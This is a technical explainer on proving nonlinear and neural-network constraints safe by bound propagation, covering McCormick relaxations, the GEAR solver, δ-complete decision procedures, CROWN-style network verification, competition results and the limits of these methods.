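A linear relaxation keeps x in the bound instead of replacing it with its range. Take x − x², the formula with the widest range in the table. The curve x² lies above all its tangents, and its tangent at x = 1/2 is x − 1/4. So x² ≥ x − 1/4, and

x − x² ≤ x − (x − 1/4) = 1/4.

The two occurrences of x cancel, and the upper bound is exact. For the lower bound, the checker needs a line above x² on [0, 1]. The secant joining the ends of the curve is y = x, which gives x − x² ≥ x − x = 0. This bound is also exact. The upper bound depends on the choice of tangent, and the tangent at x = 1/4 would give a looser bound of 0.5625.

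Linear bound propagation bounds a long formula by working back from the result to the inputs. It substitutes linear operations exactly and replaces each nonlinear one with a line or plane that lies entirely below or above it. The sign of the operation's coefficient determines which side it needs. In x − x², for instance, x² has the coefficient −1, so an upper bound on the result requires a lower bound on x². This leaves a linear expression in the inputs. Its minimum over the box is at the corner where every variable with a positive coefficient is at its lower bound and every other variable is at its upper bound.

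For a product w = xy, with x in [x₁, x₂] and y in [y₁, y₂], solvers use four planes that Garth McCormick published in 1976:

- w ≥ y₁x + x₁y − x₁y₁
- w ≥ y₂x + x₂y − x₂y₂
- w ≤ y₁x + x₂y − x₂y₁
- w ≤ y₂x + x₁y − x₁y₂

Each one comes from multiplying two differences whose signs are known. The first, for example, is (x − x₁)(y − y₁) ≥ 0 written out. If both ranges are [0, 1], the planes become w ≥ 0, w ≥ x + y − 1, w ≤ y and w ≤ x. At the centre of the box, where the true product is 1/4, they allow anything from 0 to 1/2. In general, the largest gap between the product and the planes on either side is a quarter of the product of the two widths:

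(x₂ − x₁)(y₂ − y₁)/4.

For the heater, y = 1 − x, so the planes give w ≤ x and w ≤ 1 − x, which together imply w ≤ 0.5. This is tighter than the interval bound of 1 but still twice the true maximum, because the planes have to hold for every x and y in the box, including those that don't add up to 1. Multiplying the equation x + y = 1 by x recovers the lost information. The result is x² + w = x, so w = x − x², and the tangent to x² at x = 1/2 lowers the bound to 0.25. Multiplying constraints by variables is called the reformulation-linearization technique. It adds new products, each of which needs its own relaxation, so large problems can grow quickly.

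### One constraint at a time or all together

Narrower starting ranges give a relaxation whose planes are closer to the nonlinear function, which may let the checker narrow the ranges again. Using one constraint at a time, as in the forward and backward passes, takes less computation. Optimization-based bound tightening, the earlier method of solving two linear programs per variable, uses all the constraints together.

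Using the nonlinear constraints instead of their relaxations would give the smallest possible box. But Puranik and Sahinidis point out that each minimisation may then be as hard as the original problem.

Suppose the three vehicles in the bridge plan have to deliver at least 1.4 tonnes instead of 1.6, while any two still carry at most 1 tonne together. Tightening with one constraint at a time leaves every load at [0, 1]. Minimizing x with a linear program that includes all the constraints gives 0.4, because y and z together carry at most 1 tonne. The same minimum holds for y and z, and since any two loads add up to at most 1, no load can exceed 0.6. Six linear programs, a minimum and a maximum for each load, therefore narrow all three ranges to [0.4, 0.6].

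If another constraint contains the product xy, the product's largest McCormick gap falls from 0.25 to 0.01. The checker can also represent the product with its own variable and bound that variable with a linear program. The ranges alone give an upper bound of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 on xy. The linear program also uses x + y ≤ 1 and lowers the bound to 0.26, close to the true maximum of 0.25. For this reason, *Grid-ECO* (2026), which plans sites for electric vehicle charging stations, directly tightens the bounds on the products of voltages and currents.

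The linear programs for one box differ only in what they minimise, so *Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP* (2026) treats them as a single batch. *Bound tightening in lifted formulations* (2025) notes that solvers which search by splitting boxes usually run these programs only on the starting box. A checker that never splits has only that box, so the extra computation is easier to justify.

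Tightening the bounds may still take too long just before a vehicle moves. *Strengthening AC optimal power flow relaxation through offline bound tightening and linear approximations* (2026) notes that the number of problems to solve grows with the size of the power grid and the number of rounds. Much of this work is redundant when the same grid is solved again for slightly different demand, so its method tightens the bounds in advance. A warehouse could likewise prove bounds in advance for a day's range of loads and floor conditions. These bounds hold for any plan whose box lies inside that range, as long as the plan has to meet the same constraints.

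### An obstacle with two safe sides

Better planes cannot fix every loss of precision. Suppose a vehicle drives down an aisle with a pillar in the middle. Let y be the vehicle's sideways position in metres relative to the pillar's centre, with left negative and right positive. In the aisle, y can range from −2 to 2, and the vehicle hits the pillar if y is between −0.5 and 0.5. The hard constraint is therefore y² ≥ 0.25.

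The plan is to pass on whichever side the sensors detect is free, so y will end up in [−1.2, −0.8] or [0.8, 1.2]. Both routes are safe, but a checker that keeps only one range for y has to use [−1.2, 1.2], which includes a head-on collision at y = 0.

Linear constraints don't help, because the points that satisfy them always form a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. The line from y = −1 to y = 1 runs through the pillar. Even if the checker describes the route by hundreds of positions, the average of a left route and its mirror image on the right still hits the pillar. Any convex set that contains both safe routes also contains this collision, however many linear constraints the checker adds.

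On [−2, 2], the secant above y² is the constant 4, so the constraint y² ≥ 0.25 relaxes to 4 ≥ 0.25, which is always true. The relaxed problem therefore no longer accounts for the obstacle, and optimization-based tightening returns the full aisle as the range for y.

Splitting solves this, because y² is at least 0.64 on each side and the plan is safe. With several pillars, the checker can handle each one separately if the vehicle has room to change sides between them. If it can't swerve that fast, its position at one pillar limits its position at the next, and ten pillars may require checking up to 1,024 combinations of sides. The checker doesn't need to split if the planner commits to one side or submits a separate branch for each sensor result, because each box it receives then excludes the pillar.

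### GEAR

GEAR (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a solver that applies linear bound propagation to whole sets of nonlinear constraints. It looks for the best value of an objective under constraints fᵢ(x) ≤ 0, where every variable is continuous and has a finite range. To check a plan, an operator could use GEAR to find the largest violation g that any outcome can produce.

For each box, GEAR propagates every constraint back to the inputs and obtains a linear expression ℓᵢ(x) that is never larger than fᵢ(x). Then it looks for weights νᵢ ≥ 0 such that

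ν₁ℓ₁(x) + … + νₘℓₘ(x) > 0 for every x in the box.

These are Farkas weights for the relaxed constraints, so they prove that the box contains no permitted point. GEAR can confirm them by evaluating the sum at one corner.

For example, take the constraints x² ≤ y and y ≤ x − 0.3, with x and y in [0, 1]. Together they require x − x² ≥ 0.3, which is impossible. Replacing x² with its tangent at 1/2 relaxes the first constraint to x − 1/4 − y ≤ 0, and the second can be written as y − x + 0.3 ≤ 0. Adding these gives 0.05 ≤ 0, a contradiction. Repeated tightening also finds the conflict, but it takes five or six rounds, depending on which constraint comes first. If 0.251 replaces 0.3, repeated tightening takes dozens of rounds, while adding the two linear constraints still gives a contradiction, 0.001 ≤ 0.

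GEAR keeps only one plane for each nonlinear operation, so its bounds are looser than those of a linear program with all four McCormick planes. In return, a graphics processor can bound thousands of boxes at once.

Relaxing each constraint separately also brings back the dependency problem. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this by maximizing xy for x and y in [0, 1], subject to xy ≤ 0.25. The true maximum is 0.25, but the relaxed constraint only requires x + y ≤ 1.25 and the relaxed objective is the smaller of x and y, so the computed maximum is 0.625. GEAR therefore has a second relaxation that uses the same variable for xy wherever it occurs, which lets a linear program find the true maximum.

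Zhou and colleagues tested GEAR on 505 optimisation problems with a limit of 180 seconds each. A problem counted as solved if the solver returned a permitted point and proved that no other was better by more than about 0.01%. GEAR solved 421, the commercial solver Gurobi 401 and SCIP 364. GEAR solved 16 problems that none of the six general solvers in the comparison did, all of which contain exponential, logarithmic or trigonometric terms. Together, those six solved 22 problems that GEAR did not.

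GEAR splits boxes, so these are results of search. It solved 128 of the 421 problems in its main splitting procedure, with a median of 318 boxes. Zhou and colleagues describe the other 293 as closed "at the root", before that procedure began, but this doesn't mean that GEAR solved them all without splitting:

| What closed the problem at the root | Problems |
|---|---|
| shared-variable relaxation, with its own splitting procedure | 214 |
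| plain linear bounds | 35 |
| separate bounds on each term of the objective, added up | 20 |
| a change of variables or similar step that makes the problem convex | 16 |
| special structures and other bounds | 8 |

The count of 214 includes both problems closed by the first linear program and problems that needed splitting. Bounds that clearly involved no splitting closed 71 of the 505 problems (14%), but the number closed without splitting may be much higher. Checking a plan can also be easier than solving these problems, because a plan with a comfortable margin needs only a bound below the limit, while GEAR had to find the best value almost exactly.

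The 16 convex cases show how much splitting a better formula can avoid. Zhou and colleagues give the example of √x + 1/x on [1/4, 36], which isn't convex in x but is convex in y = log x. After this change of variable, every tangent is a valid lower bound on the whole range, and nine rounds of linear programming find the minimum of 1.8899 to four digits without a split. On five test problems of this kind, Gurobi and SCIP ran out of time after thousands or millions of splits.

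GEAR is weaker on large problems with many products of variables, such as water network problems. It solved no problem with more than 1,000 variables. It also takes a few seconds to start. On problems that GEAR and at least one other general solver both solved, the fastest other solver typically needed less than a tenth of a second, while GEAR's median times ranged from 4 to 29 seconds. A checker that has to return a result before each action would need to prepare the model in advance.

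GEAR's proofs also don't guarantee that a hard constraint holds exactly. GEAR treats a constraint as satisfied if the violation is at most 10⁻⁶. It rounds outward when it checks weights, but it computes the planes in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, where a rounding error could make a proof invalid.

### What a tolerance makes decidable

No algorithm can decide all constraints with polynomials and sine when the variables range over all real numbers, even with unlimited splitting. The equation sin(πx) = 0 holds exactly when x is an integer, so these constraints can express any polynomial equation in integers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can determine, for every such equation, whether it has a solution.

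A plan's box is bounded, so it contains only finitely many whole numbers and this argument no longer applies. A plan whose worst outcome lies exactly on the limit is still a problem, because the largest value of g is then 0 and any numerical upper bound with even a small error left in it is positive. More splitting makes the error smaller but may never remove it.

Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) avoid this in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* by accepting a small tolerance δ. Their procedure establishes either that the constraints have no solution or that a slightly weaker version of them has one. *Satisfiability Modulo ODEs* (2013) defines the weaker version by replacing every condition t > 0 with t > −δ and every t ≥ 0 with t ≥ −δ.

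In a safety check, the constraints describe a violation, g > 0. The first answer proves the plan safe under the original constraint, with no tolerance. The second means that some outcome breaks the constraint or comes within δ of breaking it. For the heater with a limit of 0.26 and δ = 0.001, the procedure must prove the plan safe, because every outcome stays at least 0.01 below the limit. With a limit of exactly 0.25, either answer is correct.

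*Delta-Decidability over the Reals* (2012) proves that this approximate question is decidable for bounded variables and a wide range of functions. The proof uses the fact that a continuous function changes by less than δ on a small enough box, and that finitely many such boxes cover the plan's whole box. For constraints with exponentials and sines, approximately deciding whether a violation exists is in theory no harder than Boolean satisfiability, which is NP-complete.

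When a plan leaves choices open, the checker has to decide whether some choice is safe under all circumstances. *Satisfiability Modulo ODEs* notes that δ-complete procedures exist for bounded questions of this form too.

These guarantees depend on splitting, which can take a very long time. Zhou and colleagues need extra assumptions to prove that GEAR finishes, for instance that it always finds a nearly optimal point in a small enough box that contains a permitted one. Even then, their upper bound on the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of variables. Without splitting, a checker may fail to prove a plan safe even when the margin is generous. The plan for the aisle clears the pillar by 0.3 m on either side, so a δ-complete procedure with a tolerance of a centimetre must prove it safe, but a checker that keeps one convex set leaves it undecided.

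## Constraints given by neural networks

A learned constraint is one whose formula contains a model fitted to data. It is useful when nobody can write down a formula for the thing to be limited, such as the chance that a warehouse vehicle hits a person walking nearby, or whether readers will find a message toxic. A company can collect examples, fit a neural network to them, and require the network's output to stay below a limit. Sometimes only part of the formula is learned. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a power grid problem in which a network predicts how to run the generators for a given demand, and ordinary physical formulas then calculate whether this would overload a line or upset the balance of power.

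A trained network is a long formula, so a checker can propagate ranges of input values through it to bound its output. The resulting proof covers only the network's output, not how accurately the network predicts real collisions.

The simplest networks alternate two operations. A linear map forms weighted sums of its inputs and adds constants, and a function called ReLU then replaces every negative result with zero:

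z = Wx + b, h = max(0, z).

Training sets the weights W and the constants b. The next layer applies the same operations to h instead of x, and the last layer is usually a linear map without ReLU. Each entry of z, together with its ReLU, is a neuron. Each network in ACAS Xu, a standard set of test networks for aircraft collision avoidance, has five inputs, six layers of 50 neurons and about 13,000 weights.

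A network that predicts a probability usually ends with a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which increases with z. Keeping the probability at or below 1% is therefore the same as keeping z at or below about −4.6, so the checker can leave out the sigmoid.

### Intervals through a network

Interval bound propagation applies the interval rules one layer at a time. Let W⁺ contain the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. If the inputs lie between l and u, then z lies between

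W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

ReLU is increasing, so the checker applies it to both bounds and passes the results to the next layer.

Take a network with one input and two neurons,

g(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

where x lies in [−1, 1] and the constraint is g(x) ≤ 1.5. This network computes the absolute value of x, so its output never exceeds 1. But the interval rules put x and −x in [−1, 1], each ReLU in [0, 1] and the sum in [0, 2]. The limit falls inside that range, so the checker is undecided.

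To reach 2, x would have to be 1 in one neuron and −1 in the other. This is the dependency problem again, and it is severe in networks because each input usually feeds many neurons. When the bounds are inconclusive, complete verifiers split the box and try again, as Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) explain in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*. Better bounds can often make splitting unnecessary.

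### The triangle and substitution

Linear bound propagation, which the previous section used for squares and products, keeps x in the bounds so that repeated occurrences of x can cancel. For neural networks, it is called CROWN or DeepPoly, which *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) treats as equivalent. For each neuron, DeepPoly stores a pair of numbers and a pair of linear expressions, and each pair consists of a lower and an upper bound (*Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, 2025).

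Suppose a neuron's input z lies in [l, u]. If l is at least 0, ReLU leaves z unchanged, and if u is at most 0, the result is always 0. Both cases are exact. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable, and the graph of ReLU has a bend inside the range. The smallest convex set that contains this graph is a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its top side gives the upper bound

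ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 works as a lower bound, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. CROWN uses whichever of α = 0 and α = 1 leaves less area between the lower and upper lines, which is α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise.

The checker then substitutes from the output back to the inputs, as in the previous section. For an upper bound on the output, it replaces each ReLU with its upper line if its coefficient is positive and its lower line if its coefficient is negative, then writes each z in terms of the previous layer. Once only the inputs remain, the expression has the form a·x + c. Its maximum over the box is a⁺u + a⁻l + c, where l and u are now the input bounds and a⁺ and a⁻ are the positive and negative parts of a.

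For a lower bound, the checker swaps the upper and lower lines and takes the minimum over the box, a⁺l + a⁻u + c.

In the example, both neurons have inputs in [−1, 1], so the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (−x + 1)/2. When they are added, x cancels and the sum is 1, so the output is at most 1, which proves the constraint. The lower lines, x and −x, add up to 0, so the computed range is [0, 1], which is exact.

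Each neuron's lines depend on l and u, so the checker first needs bounds on every hidden neuron. It can get these from interval propagation or from a separate backward calculation starting at each hidden layer. An added neuron, ReLU(g(x) − 1.5), shows the difference between the two methods. It measures how far g exceeds its limit of 1.5, and the true excess is always 0.

| Bounds on the added neuron's input | Bounds on the output | Range of the input | Upper bound on the excess |
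|---|---|---|---|
| intervals | intervals | [−1.5, 0.5] | 0.5 |
| intervals | linear | [−1.5, 0.5] | 0.25 |
| linear | linear | [−1.5, −0.5] | 0 |

In the last row, the added neuron is no longer unstable, so it needs no approximation. But computing hidden bounds can take a lot of computation. For L layers of n neurons, running the network takes about Ln² multiplications, while full CROWN takes a number proportional to L²n³. An ACAS Xu network needs about 13,000 multiplications for one run, 26,000 for interval propagation and 2.8 million for CROWN. LeCates and Wu save some of this work by keeping the interval bounds wherever they are already exact, as in the first layer.

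Other activation functions also need a line above and below the curve. A sigmoid curves upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. On a range that stays on one side of zero, LeCates and Wu use the line through the two endpoints for one bound and a tangent for the other. If the range contains zero, the line through the endpoints may cross the curve. In that case, the upper line starts at the left endpoint and is tangent to the curve further right, and the lower line starts at the right endpoint and is tangent further left.

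Some constraints compare outputs. An ACAS Xu network has five outputs, one for each turn advisory, and the system gives the advisory with the smallest output. To prove that it never advises a certain turn, the checker must show that that turn's output is never the smallest. Bounding each output separately would discard the terms they share. LeCates and Wu instead add the differences between outputs to the network as one more linear layer, so the shared terms cancel during substitution.

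### Better slopes and groups of neurons

CROWN's rule for choosing α looks at one neuron at a time and can choose badly for the network as a whole. Suppose x lies in [−2, 1] and the constraint is

x − ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5.

The left side is never positive, so the constraint always holds. The neuron's upper bound, 1, is smaller than the magnitude of its lower bound, −2, so CROWN sets α = 0. ReLU has a negative coefficient in the constraint, so the checker uses the lower line, which is 0, and finds an upper bound of 1 for the left side. This is no better than the interval bound, and the checker still cannot prove the constraint.

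For a slope α in [0, 1], the bound is the maximum of (1 − α)x over the box, which is 1 − α. Raising α from 0 to 1 lowers the bound to 0 and proves the constraint. α-CROWN finds slopes like this by gradient descent. It calculates how the final bound changes with each slope, moves all the slopes a little in the direction that tightens the bound, and resets any slope that leaves [0, 1] to the nearest end. In this example, two steps of 0.5 raise α from 0 to 1.

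Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so poor optimisation can loosen the bound but never produces a wrong verdict. The checker can stop optimising as soon as the bound proves the constraint. Optimising the slopes does not require dividing the problem into cases, so a checker without search can do it.

The slopes that give the best upper bound on the output may differ from those that give the best lower bound, so LeCates and Wu optimise the two separately. Their program, Luna, also adjusts the slopes it uses for hidden bounds. Since the optimiser only tightens the output bound, it might loosen a hidden bound, which could make more neurons unstable. Luna prevents this by always keeping the tightest hidden bounds found so far. Optimisation takes extra time because every step repeats the full CROWN calculation.

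Slopes cannot help where the loss comes from the top side of the triangle, which has no free slope. Take two neurons,

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

with x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1]. Each neuron's input lies in [−2, 2], and the two upper lines add up to x₁ + 2, so the bound on h₁ + h₂ is 3. The true maximum is 2. If both neurons are positive, they add up to 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, the sum is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, again at most 2, and otherwise it is 0.

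Linear programming with both full triangles also gives 3, because each triangle separately allows 1.5 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The checker can close the gap by adding the joint constraint h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2. Boetius and colleagues list such multi-neuron relaxations among the established ways of bounding a network. Proving one of these constraints may require checking every combination of active and inactive neurons in the group. The number of combinations can double with each neuron, so the groups have to be small. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, uses a related technique called cutting planes, which adds further linear constraints to tighten the relaxation.

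### From a required output to the inputs

A planner choosing from a range of speeds may need to find which of them could keep the predicted collision risk below the limit. The inputs that lead to a given set of outputs are that set's preimage. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) presents INVPROP, a method that computes an over-approximation of the preimage. Like bound tightening, INVPROP uses the output constraint to shrink the ranges of the inputs.

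In the two-neuron example, suppose g(x) must be at most 0.5. The permitted inputs are then [−0.5, 0.5]. To bound x from above, choose a number γ ≥ 0 and consider

x + γ(0.5 − g(x)).

For every permitted x, the term in brackets is zero or positive, so the expression is at least x. An upper bound on the expression over the original box is therefore an upper bound on every permitted x. With lower slopes of 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, linear bound propagation gives g(x) ≥ x. If γ = 1, the expression is at most x + 0.5 − x = 0.5, so x ≤ 0.5. Swapping the slopes gives x ≥ −0.5 in the same way.

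INVPROP uses gradient steps to find good values for γ and the slopes, without a linear programming solver. With γ = 0, it ignores the output constraint and becomes ordinary bound propagation.

The same method can prove safety. Suppose there is a violation, so g(x) ≥ 1.5. Then x + γ(g(x) − 1.5) is again at least x. We already know that g(x) ≤ 1, so with γ = 5 the expression is at most 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. This means x ≤ −1.5, which is impossible for x in [−1, 1], so there is no violation.

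INVPROP can also tighten the bounds on hidden neurons. Bounds in early layers may then depend on bounds in later layers, so it repeats the calculation in rounds. On a ten-step control problem, Kotha and colleagues found that these rounds made the bounds on hidden neurons about a hundred times tighter and the computed preimage about ten thousand times smaller.

In the control problem, a small network steers a moving object with a position and a velocity, and the task is to find which starting states lead into an obstacle ten steps later. INVPROP took 17.9 seconds to compute a region with 1.46 times the area of the true one. The best earlier method, ReBreach-LP, took 42.9 seconds and returned a region about 4,000 times too large, even though it split the input box. Kotha and colleagues estimated these ratios from a million sampled states, but the computed regions are guaranteed to contain every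 state that leads into the obstacle.

A second experiment shows the drawback of using a single convex region. The network has an extra output for data unlike its training examples, and the aim is to enclose all the inputs that the network classifies as similar to those examples.

| Method | Area relative to the true region | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| INVPROP | 4.39 | 3.8 |
| mixed-integer programming | 1.47 | 1,562 |
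| INVPROP on four parts of the input box | 1.14 | 12.0 |

Mixed-integer programming represents every ReLU exactly but returns one convex region. The true region is not convex, so this method cannot remove all the excess area. Splitting the box into four parts gives a better result in under a hundredth of the time.

Output constraints also help on larger networks. Kotha and colleagues added INVPROP to α,β-CROWN and tested it on an object detector with 167,000 neurons. With a limit of five minutes per case, α,β-CROWN proved 48 of 116 difficult cases without INVPROP and 54 with it. Both versions could also split a case into subproblems.

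### Speed and tightness in Luna

Luna is a C++ program that implements interval propagation, CROWN and α-CROWN. LeCates and Wu compared it with auto_LiRPA, the Python library that α,β-CROWN uses to compute its bounds. They ran α-CROWN in both programs with 20 optimisation steps on 11 sets of problems from the 2025 competition. Both programs finished every problem on a graphics processor. The table gives averages for five of the sets, with Luna's result first.

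| Problems | Weights in the network | Width of the output range | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentence classification | 4,000 | 18.82; 18.82 | 2.3; 8.4 |
| safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 4.27; 4.38 | 3.8; 13.1 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 864; 879 | 3.9; 13.1 |
| image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 4.23; 4.23 | 13.3; 25.4 |
| two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 293; 303 | 14.5; 21.2 |

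The widths are comparable only within a row, because the networks' outputs have different scales. They also don't show how many constraints the bounds prove, because that depends on where each range lies relative to its limit.

For small networks, starting the program takes much of the time. On an ordinary processor, Luna takes 0.53 seconds to start and auto_LiRPA about 4.8 seconds. Luna averaged 0.47 seconds for a whole sentence-classification problem on this type of processor, so a checker that stays loaded between plans could probably answer much faster. Larger networks benefit from a graphics processor. Without one, auto_LiRPA timed out on every problem with the larger of the two CIFAR-100 networks, even with a five-minute limit.

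Luna uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic without outward rounding, so its bounds are sound only up to rounding errors. LeCates and Wu consider proof production an important addition.

### How much propagation proves without splitting

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program entered in the 2026 competition, checks properties without splitting. It first looks for a counterexample, then tries to prove the property with CROWN and α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if neither step succeeds. It proved 544 properties in the main track, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, which splits. The difference is partly because SuperSimple took part in only 17 of the 24 sets of problems. The number of properties proved varied greatly between sets (Ladner and colleagues).

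| Problems | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| malware classification | 120 | 121 |
| image classification with short time limits | 21 | 25 |
| distorted handwritten digits | 53 | 64 |
| ACAS Xu | 54 | 139 |
| sentence classification | 161 | 418 |
| power grids | 17 | 62 |
| safety certificates for control systems | 0 | 6 |
| image classification (CIFAR-100) | 0 | 127 |

The CIFAR-100 result understates what propagation can do, because the organisers of that set had removed the images that plain CROWN could already verify. SuperSimple may also have run out of time, since it had 100 seconds per image and no graphics processor. In Luna's tests on ordinary processors, auto_LiRPA, on which SuperSimple is built, averaged 137 seconds for α-CROWN on the smaller CIFAR-100 network.

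The size of the box is a more likely reason for the other results than network size, which doesn't explain them because the malware networks have 100,000 to 1.5 million weights and the control networks have at most 4,000. Image problems typically allow only small changes to one example, so most neurons stay on one side of zero and need no approximation. The control problems cover every possible state of the system, which leaves many more neurons unstable.

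For text, it is hard to decide what the box should contain. The sentence classifiers recognise questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, or requests for medical advice. A language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers. According to Ladner and colleagues, the designers of these problems reworded each sentence in several ways, converted the rewordings too, and took the smallest box containing all the results. A proof covers every point in that box, but another rewording of the same sentence may fall outside it. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. α,β-CROWN verified 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662.

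### Transformers

In these sentence problems, the checker verifies only the small classifier and treats the language model's output as given. Verifying the language model itself would mean carrying bounds through a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer's attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input. For each pair of words, attention multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. A function called softmax turns these sums into weights, which then multiply a third set of vectors.

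Each product of two uncertain quantities needs McCormick planes, two above it and two below. Linear bound propagation can pass on only one plane per side, because keeping both would double the number of expressions again and again. The standard method for transformers always uses the same plane, even where the other is tighter. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, found a way to combine them. If p and q are the two upper planes, the smaller of them is

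p − ReLU(p − q).

Replacing this ReLU with its lower line α(p − q) gives the plane (1 − α)p + αq, a weighted average of p and q. The checker can then optimise α as it does for ordinary neurons. For the heater in the previous section, the upper planes are x and 1 − x. Either one alone gives an upper bound of 1, but their average gives 0.5.

Liu and colleagues tested their bounds on ten models that judge whether a text is positive or negative, with 140 tasks for each model. On most tasks, the bounds were tighter than the standard method's, but they took longer to compute. The models included TinyBERT, a compressed language model, and none of them generates text. Liu and colleagues describe transformer verification as still at a very early stage.

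The transformers in the 2026 competition's image-classification problems are much smaller than language models. To make verification feasible, the designers reduced them to two or three layers, three attention heads and at most 76,000 weights. A language model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards, is about 90,000 times as large. Ladner and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper, *ZonoGPT*, that works towards verifying large GPT models. For now, a checker is more likely to get a proof about toxic text by verifying a small classifier, and that proof would not cover the language model.

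## What bound propagation cannot prove about neural networks

Bound propagation fails to prove some true constraints, even for networks with only a few neurons. Several theorems establish which methods fail and how badly. Larger networks also take longer to check.

### Why exact verification is hard

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input in a given box makes a ReLU network break a given constraint on its output. A network can encode a logical formula, so proving the network safe can be as hard as proving that the formula has no solution. Ladner and colleagues describe SAT ReLU, a set of test problems that encode random formulas as networks. The designer knows in advance which formulas have solutions, so the problems can be used to find bugs in verifiers.

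Each formula is a list of clauses with three conditions, such as "p or q or not r". The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, and a single hidden layer. Two kinds of term are enough to build it:

- For each clause, ReLU(1 − a − b − c), where a, b and c are the values of the three conditions. If the inputs are 0 or 1, this term is 1 when all three conditions are false and 0 otherwise.
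- For each input x, ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which equals the smaller of x and 1 − x. It is 0 only when x is 0 or 1.

The network adds up each kind of term separately, and a violation is an input that makes both sums 0. Such an input exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

Linear bound propagation can fail even on a small network. Three variables have eight possible assignments, and eight clauses can each rule out one. The resulting network has 14 neurons and no violation. When all three inputs are 1/2, every clause term is ReLU(−1/2) = 0. The other terms, x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x, are actually 1/2 there, but the top side of the triangle for ReLU(2x − 1) is the line x, so the relaxation also allows x − x = 0. The relaxed problem therefore has a solution, and tightening doesn't narrow the range of any input. Splitting two of the inputs at 1/2 gives four cases, and linear bounds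 rule out a violation in each. For longer formulas, the number of cases can grow exponentially.

Bound propagation with a fixed number of passes runs in polynomial time. Since the verification problem is NP-complete, bound propagation almost certainly cannot prove some constraints that are true.

### Three points that defeat intervals

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove a limit that holds however much time the checker has. They consider a network with one input whose output must be negative at −2, positive at 0 and negative at 2. The output must also keep the same sign within a distance ε of each point, for any ε below 1, which is half the gap between neighbouring points. ReLU networks that meet these requirements exist, but for each of them there is some ε below 1 for which interval arithmetic cannot prove that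 the signs are right.

The network's output is negative just to the left of −1 and positive just to the right, so by continuity it is 0 at −1. For the same reason, it is 0 at 1. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network gives the same output at two inputs, some range strictly between them has a computed interval that contains that output. So some range [a, b] strictly between −1 and 1 has a computed interval that contains 0, even though the true output is positive throughout that range. If ε is large enough for [−ε, ε] to cover [a, b], bound propagation cannot prove that the output is positive on [−ε, ε].

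An example shows how small the unproved part can be. Let clip(z) be z limited to the range from 0 to 1, which a network can compute as 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(z)). For a steepness k, take

f(x) = 2·clip(k(x + 1) + 1/2) + 2·clip(k(1 − x) + 1/2) − 3.

With k = 5, the output is 1 on [−0.9, 0.9] and −1 on [1.1, 2.9] and [−2.9, −1.1]. The interval rules compute these values exactly. At ε = 0.95, each clip lies in [0.75, 1], so the computed lower bound is 2·0.75 + 2·0.75 − 3 = 0 and the proof fails, although the true minimum is 0.5. In general, intervals prove the constraint for every ε below 1 − 1/(4k). This limit rises to 0.995 with k = 50, but it stays below 1 for every k.

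The three-point theorem is consistent with an apparently opposite theorem that Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020. They showed that for any continuous function on a box and any error, however small, there is a ReLU network that approximates the function within that error and whose interval bounds are equally accurate. Their network can depend on the chosen error. In the three-point theorem, the network is fixed first, and there is always a range where its output comes closer to 0 than its interval error, because the output approaches 0 at −1 and 1. If the constraint only has to hold up to ε = 0.9, the network with k = 5 is enough.

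The approximation theorem is less useful for a network that is already trained. A provable network that computes nearly the same function exists, but Mirman and colleagues cite a proof that converting arbitrary networks into such a form is NP-hard.

Networks with one hidden layer face a stricter limit, even when the input ranges are well apart. Mirman and colleagues consider the points 2, 4, 6 and so on, with required outputs that alternate between −1 and 1. They prove that with ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, intervals cannot prove that such a network's output has the right sign everywhere within a distance α of every point. For α = 0.1, the limit applies with 25 or more points. A one-hidden-layer network can classify any number of these points correctly, so the limit comes from the interval rules.

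### The convex barrier

Linear relaxations avoid some of these failures, but relaxing each neuron separately still loses information. The larger of two inputs is

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The larger of two inputs in [0, 1] is at most 1, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5. Baader and colleagues proved in 2024 that no ReLU network computing the larger of two inputs has exact bounds under a relaxation that treats each neuron separately, so rewriting the network cannot remove this error completely. Researchers call this limit the single-neuron convex barrier.

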